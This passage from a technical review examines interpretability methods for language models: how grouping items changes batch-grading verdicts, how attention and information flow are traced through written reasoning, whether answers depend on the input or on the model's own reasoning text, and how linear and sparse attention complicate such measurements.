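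Running Li and colleagues' joint version on the paired lists, with the mask blocking attention between candidates, would also help show where the model compares them. If it still solved the pairs, it would have to compare the candidates after reading them, most likely at the answer position. If it failed, part of the comparison would probably happen at the candidates' own tokens. But the mask itself might have caused the failure, and ruling that out would require training a version with the mask in place.

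### Items that should not affect one another

In batch grading, a model gives each item its own grade. The right grade doesn't depend on the other items in the prompt, so any influence between them is a side effect. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured this influence on three tasks with 2,000 items each: grading social-media comments for harm, grading students' short answers against a reference answer, and rating reviews with one to five stars. They randomly divided the items into batches of 25 twice and counted how many decisions, such as whether a comment counted as harmful, changed between the two divisions.

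Regrouping the items changed 11–22% of the decisions on harm and short answers in five models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. Some decisions would change anyway, so Xie and Alanwar also tested renaming the items' labels and rewording the instruction, without regrouping anything. The larger of these two effects was 4.2–8.4% of decisions. This baseline, which the masking test lacked, shows that the regrouping itself mattered. In four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, regrouping changed 6–15% of decisions.

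Agreement with human labels hardly registered this. AUROC, the probability that a model grades a random positive item above a random negative one, differed from grading the items one at a time by between −0.033 and +0.010. Xie and Alanwar explain why with a formula for the share of two-way decisions that differ between two runs:

$$F=e_1+e_2-2e_{12}$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates of the two runs, and $e_{12}$ is the share of items that both get wrong. Two runs with error rates of 30% can differ on no items if they make the same errors, or on 60% of items if they have no errors in common.

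They also show why small influences can change many decisions. Suppose the model gives each item a hidden score and decides by whether it exceeds a threshold. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is at its median, and the batch accounts for a share *D* of the scores' variance, then regrouping changes a fraction

$$F=\frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}$$

of the decisions. A share of 1% changes 4.5% of decisions, and a share of 10% changes 14.4%. Many changed selections, as in the masking test, therefore need not mean that the items exchange much information. It may be enough that many decisions are close.

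The star-rating results support this reading. The models agreed very closely with the true ratings, and regrouping changed the written rating for 16–21% of reviews but only 2.9–3.9% of the decisions about whether a review had at least four stars.

### Which routes carry the influence

A model that grades a batch writes the verdicts one after another, so an item's verdict can depend on the text of neighboring items and on the verdicts already written. To separate these influences, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote the verdict on a target item, edited the text so far, and recorded the new probabilities. They placed the target in the middle or at the end of the batch.

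| Edit | Target decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts taken from another batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbors' texts taken from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both taken from the other batch | 9–22% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the neighbors get when graded alone | 2–12% |

Both channels clearly matter, but the first two rows probably overstate the effect of each in normal use. Changing both at once had less effect than the two separate changes added together, and in seven of ten cases less than either change alone. Verdicts that don't match the texts seem to disrupt the model by themselves.

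The edits don't show whether the neighbors' texts act through the target's own tokens or directly on the position where the model writes its verdict. The first item's tokens can't attend to any neighbor, and the model writes that item's verdict before any other, so the neighbors can affect it only after the model has read the whole list. When Xie and Alanwar reordered the other items, 4.0% of decisions on first items changed, compared with 9.9–11.8% for items they held in place further down. Most of the influence on later items therefore seems to come from their tokens attending to earlier items or from the verdicts already written. A judge that names a single winner writes no earlier verdicts, so only attention to earlier items remains.

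### Why influence is not comparison

Xie and Alanwar found that an item's result depended more on the order of its neighbors than on which neighbors they were. If the model compared the item with all its neighbors, their order should hardly matter. On the scale of the hidden scores, the order of the neighbors accounted for 42–69% of the difference between two random groupings, and the item's own place in the batch for 9–32%. In a more precise experiment that graded each batch in nine orders, the effect of which items shared the batch, averaged over order and place, was 11–22%.

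If the model compared each item with the whole batch and reached the same result in any order, that could explain only this last part. Some of the order effect might still come from partial comparisons, because an item's tokens can attend only to the items before it, and reordering changes which ones those are. But much of the order effect could equally have a simpler cause, such as a run of harsh verdicts making another harsh verdict more likely.

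Judging several criteria in one call can change the verdicts even when there are no rival items. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had model judges check a single answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentions a side effect, either one per call or all in one call. They took the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict. Judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the verdicts less repeatable in seven of eight.

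The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more likely to accept a criterion at every position, especially in the first part and middle of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. When Zhang and colleagues used the verdicts as rewards to train other models, the joint calls gave better results in only six of sixteen comparisons. Any number of criteria in a call can be accepted, so these shifts can't come from weighing rival answers. A longer prompt and a growing series of verdicts are apparently enough to produce them.

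To find out whether batch grading involves comparison, an analyst would have to make the neighboring comments more or less severe and check which way the target comment's grade moves. For example, the analyst could replace mild neighbors with severe ones while keeping the number, length and order of the comments and the earlier verdicts the same. If the target comment then consistently gets a milder grade, the model is grading it relative to its neighbors. If the grade goes up as often as down, the neighbors influence it but don't serve as a standard of comparison.

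## What changes when the model writes out its reasoning or uses other kinds of attention?

Most of the measurements so far start from the answer position, in prompts where the model names its choice immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, often at length. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a model whose responses to math problems averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. By the end of such a response, the model's own text usually contains its choice, so the final token can get the answer letter from that text without attending to any of the items.

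### Where to measure

Suppose the model responds to the spoon prompt with "A is wrong, because both spoons have the same temperature. B explains the feeling by heat flow. So B is best. Answer:" and then the letter "B". The last position may attend mostly to "So B is best", and the item attention shares of A, B and C may all be tiny there. But the model could have attended strongly to the items while it wrote the earlier sentences, so the analyst has to measure the shares at several positions.

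| Position | What the model writes next | Attention to measure |
|---|---|---|
| After "A is" | "wrong" | to answer A and the question |
| During the second sentence | its assessment of B | to answer B, and to A if the model compares them |
| After "So" | "B" | to all three answers and to the remarks about them |
| After "Answer:" | "B" | to "So B is best" and to all three answers |

The position after "So" is the closest equivalent of the old answer position, because the model first commits to a letter there. Answer C never appears in the reasoning, so we can't tell from the text whether the model considered it. Attention from the reasoning tokens to C could at least show whether they had access to it.

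Information about B can reach the final letter by two routes. Reasoning tokens can attend to B and store some of its content in their vectors, which later tokens can attend to. B can also influence which words the model writes, and each written word re-enters the network at the lowest layer as a new token. If an analyst blocks all attention to answer B but leaves the finished text in place, later tokens can still attend to the words "So B is best". To cut both routes, the analyst has to block attention to B while the model writes its reasoning again.

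Blocking only the final token's attention misses even more. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) did this in a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. When the question came last in the prompt, blocking the final token's attention to it lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. The tokens of punctuation and fixed wording between the question and the answer could still attend to the question and pass its content on. Written reasoning adds hundreds or thousands of tokens that can do the same.

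*When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) used a broader intervention. After the model had processed the prompt, the researchers blocked everything it generated from attending to the question by setting those attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest. In some cases, the model then stopped writing out its thinking. Blocking attention to a single candidate in the same way would test whether the model needs to reread that item while it reasons. It would not remove any information about the item already contained in the model's representations of later items and the closing request.

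### Does the answer depend on the items or on the text about them?

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested this directly with images. Vision-language models answered two-option questions, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Zhang removed the concluding sentence from a model's written reasoning, kept the rest fixed, and replaced the image with a matching one in which the other shape was in front. On a scale where 0 means the answer ignores the image and 100 means it follows the image, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.3 when it answered directly but only 8.4 with its own reasoning in the prompt. Across seven open models, the scores with reasoning were between 2.0 and 8.9. With mirrored photographs, the average fell from 69.6 without reasoning to 3.4 with it.

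The image stayed in the prompt, so the models could have checked it. Text length doesn't explain the result either. When Zhang gave the models neutral filler as long as the reasoning, in a separate turn, their accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering.

The written text doesn't fully determine the answer letter, though. Zhang examined 3,014 cases in which a model was right when it answered directly and wrong after reasoning. In 57% of them, the reasoning ended with a false statement about the shapes. In another 24%, the statement was true but the model chose the wrong option, mostly when the question asked for the converse of what it had written ("behind" instead of "in front"). An analyst therefore still has to examine how the model gets from the text to the letter.

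Some of the strongest closed models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the swapped image even when it contradicted a correct statement they had written about the original. So not every model relies only on its written reasoning when it gives its final answer.

The test would be easy to adapt from images to candidate items. The analyst could keep the reasoning about the spoons, swap the texts of answers A and B under their labels, and see whether the final letter changes. If it doesn't, attention from the last position to B's text can't explain much about the choice.

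Attention measurements fit this picture but are harder to interpret. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. While writing their final solutions, these models attended substantially to their reasoning and much less to the question. This could partly be because the questions were short and far from the solutions. Some heads in the early layers spread their attention almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions, which automatically favors the longest part of the text. Other heads, in the middle layers, moved through the reasoning in order as the model wrote its solution. The researchers also found that changing internal states at key reasoning tokens could flip the answer, which is better evidence than attention that the model used those tokens.

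*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) adds a useful control by shuffling the sentences of the reasoning and measuring again what share of attention the reasoning receives. If the share stays the same, the model may be attending to that region regardless of its content. On 15 math problems, the final token of a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 29% of its attention to the reasoning, and the paper attributes most of this to the reasoning's position. In DeepSeek-R1, the original reasoning received 7 to 19 percentage points more attention than the shuffled version. The control can miss some attention to content, though, because a head that attends to a particular number will do so in either version.

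Only *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, measured attention to several options while the model reasoned. When the model answered correctly, the correct option had received clearly more attention than the others. When it answered wrongly, attention to the option it chose and to the correct one did not differ significantly. This second result is more relevant here, because it means that attention didn't reveal the model's choice when that choice was wrong. The paper concludes that attention to the right option is necessary but not sufficient for correct reasoning, although a correlation can't establish that it is necessary.

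### Tracing flow toward the answer

A trace through written reasoning has to follow information from the items to the notes and from the notes to the answer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, developed a method for this called FlowTracer. It first averages the attention weights over heads and layers, which gives one number $W_{ik}$ for the attention from a later token *k* to an earlier token *i*. It then works backward from the answer and computes how much of each token's influence can reach it:

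$$h(\text{answer})=1,\qquad h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k)$$

In these invented weights, each answer in the spoon prompt and each remark about an answer counts as one token. All remaining attention goes to the prompt's first token.

| Attention from | to A | to B | to C | to the remark on A | to the remark on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark on A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| Remark on B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | |
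| Answer position | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The answer position gives the three items equal attention, but A scores 0.11, B 0.25 and C 0.07 because the remark on B has an *h* of 0.50 and the remark on A has 0.15. About four fifths of B's score comes through the remark on B.

Next, FlowTracer replaces each weight with $W_{ik}h(k)/h(i)$. The new weights out of every token sum to 1, so no flow goes to digressions that never reach the answer. Finally, the method divides one unit of flow equally among the question's tokens and follows it forward. Tokens that carry a lot of this flow are hubs.

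The forward step identifies hubs in the reasoning, but it can't rank candidate items. Every prompt token starts with the same amount of flow, and all of it reaches the answer, so an item of 14 tokens contributes more than twice as much as one of 6, regardless of the attention weights. The backward score *h* depends on the weights, but it is biased toward the start of the prompt. In the example, the first token scores exactly 1, more than any item, because every backward path ends there. An analyst would have to normalize *h* for position before comparing items.

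The hubs were mostly punctuation marks, line breaks, mathematical operators and variable names that recur throughout the solution. Nouns and verbs generally carried little flow. To test whether the hubs matter, Dong and colleagues masked 20% of the tokens in solutions to grade-school math problems, which stopped those tokens from passing information forward. They then had Qwen3-4B-Base generate again.

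| Tokens masked | Final answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

High-flow tokens clearly mattered more than the others. Dong and colleagues call the effect of masking random or low-flow tokens minimal, which is hard to reconcile with answers changing in almost 30% of the random cases. Each problem has one right answer, so a change that didn't affect correctness must have replaced one wrong answer with another or written the same number differently. About two thirds of the changes when high-flow tokens were masked were of this kind.

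The test also doesn't show why the hubs matter. A line break could hold a summary of the preceding step, much as the line break after an option holds the information that decision heads read. It could also be an attention sink, and masking a sink can disrupt a model even if the token carries no content. The test didn't include masking the 20% of tokens with the highest raw attention, which would have shown whether the flow calculation adds anything. Dong and colleagues compared flow with raw attention only in training, where they gave selected tokens more weight in the updates. For Qwen3-8B with short responses, average accuracy on math benchmarks was 43.4% with flow-selected tokens, 41.3% with attention-selected tokens and 39.4% with equal weights.

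### Blocking whole sentences

Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later attention to one sentence of the reasoning at a time, in every head and layer, while keeping the written text unchanged. They then measured how much the model's predicted probabilities for the tokens in each later sentence changed. This gives a map of which sentences depend on which, which FlowTracer's test can't provide because it masks many scattered tokens at once and checks only the final answer. However, the map is based on changes in predictions for existing text, not changes in the final answer.

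To validate the map, the researchers compared it with a method that doesn't alter attention. They had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the later sentences and answers. The two methods' measures of how sentences affect one another had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is to be expected because resampling lets a sentence change all the words that follow, while blocking attention leaves those words in place, including any conclusions the blocked sentence helped produce.

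In a problem about binary digits, for example, the model was heading for the wrong answer of 20 until sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. Resampling showed a sharp rise in expected accuracy at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer immediately after it showed no rise, because the model had not yet done the calculation. In a choice among items, a sentence such as "Let me check whether wood gives off heat" could matter just as much for answer C without containing a verdict.

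Bogdan and colleagues also found "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. These sentences mostly make a plan, express doubt or check a result, and seldom calculate. The researchers averaged attention over all the tokens in a sentence, so a sentence could score high because of its final period alone. Their finding may therefore be compatible with FlowTracer's punctuation hubs, though the two seem to conflict. They also caution that a sentence's position affects these scores, and that blocking a whole sentence puts the model into an unfamiliar state.

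The evidence from both studies concerns single problems. Bogdan and colleagues examined 20 solutions to 10 math problems by one model, and FlowTracer's masking test used math problems without options. Dong and colleagues also reformatted some answers as multiple choice, finding that 93% of the high-flow tokens stayed the same, and trained a model on multiple-choice questions. But they did not measure flow from the individual options. It is still unknown whether a model that reasons about several items also collects its assessment of each one at a few hubs.

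### Linear and sparse attention

Some newer models replace part of their softmax attention with linear attention. Such a layer doesn't look back at each earlier token when it needs information. It keeps a running memory, to which every token adds something and from which every token reads. In the simplest version,

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+k_t v_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=q_t^{\top}M_t=\sum_{j\le t}(q_t\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

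where $M_t$ is the memory after token *t* and $o_t$ is what the token reads from it. The product $q_t\cdot k_j$ plays the role of an attention weight, but it can be negative, and the products don't sum to 1. There is no share of attention to divide among the items. In many versions, learned gates also make the memory fade. If it keeps 90% of its content at each token, an item that ended 20 tokens ago retains only 12% of its original strength.

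Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* because Qwen3.5-9B, the model they studied, has both softmax and linear attention layers. They used pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" In the softmax layers, they added up the weighted value vectors that a position receives from a group of tokens and replaced this sum with the one from the paired question. In the linear layers, they kept only that group's value vectors and left the queries, keys and gates unchanged, to isolate what the group contributed through the memory.

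This approach should also work for the tokens of a candidate item. It gives a contribution vector in both kinds of layer, whereas attention shares exist only in the softmax layers. An item could have a low share in every softmax layer and still affect the answer through the memory. But the boundaries between items are less exact, because the linear layers first apply a short convolution that mixes each token with its neighbors. The first tokens of answer B may therefore contain information from the end of answer A.

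Effect sizes in this study can't be compared across models, because each model had its own set of successful cases, from 423 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B to 2,304 for Qwen. The replacements at the final position also continued while Qwen generated its answer, but affected only the prompt in the other models. Yoon and colleagues warn that the Qwen curves are not a matched comparison with the others. In Gemma 3 12B, the direct path from "not" to the final token accounted for only 1.3% of the difference between the two questions, while paths through words like "the capital of" accounted for 15 to 22%. Examining only the answer position can therefore miss the main route, even when the question is short and the model writes out no reasoning.

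A sparse attention layer selects some of the earlier tokens and applies softmax only to those, so an unselected item gets a weight of exactly zero. The remaining tokens share all the attention, as in a knockout, so B's share can rise even if it matches the query no better. The analyst also needs the layer's selection scores, which determine whether an item can receive any attention. Knockouts become harder to interpret too, because blocking B before the selection frees its places for other tokens.

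### Getting the attention weights

Even when a model uses ordinary softmax attention, its attention weights may not be available after a run, because fast attention code computes them in small blocks and discards them after use. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one head has about 67 million weights, so a model with 1,024 heads has nearly 69 billion, which would take about 137 gigabytes to store at two bytes each. The weights from a single answer position take up only about 17 megabytes, and an analyst can recompute them from the saved queries and keys. This saving is smaller when the model writes out its reasoning, because the analyst then needs the weights from many positions.

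Dong and colleagues solved the problem by processing each finished text a second time with code that keeps the attention weights, then averaging them into one map per text. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the second pass and the flow calculation together took 11 seconds of a 275-second training step for Qwen3-8B. The analyst has to check that a second run reproduces the first. When Yoon and colleagues reran Qwen3.5-9B without intervention, it gave the stored answer to 2,251 of 2,304 original questions and to 2,187 of the negated ones. They therefore compared each intervention with a new baseline from the same setup.

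Outsiders can't read a closed model's attention weights or block links between tokens, so Yoon and colleagues could only count how often GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated their original answer when the question was negated (52% and 40% of cases, respectively). Zhang's method of swapping an input while holding the written reasoning fixed is more informative because it separates reliance on the input from reliance on the written reasoning. But some closed models hide part of their reasoning. In one of Zhang's examples, Claude Opus 5.5 overrode its earlier text after 196 hidden reasoning tokens, and an outsider can't tell what those tokens contained or which parts of the prompt they attended to.
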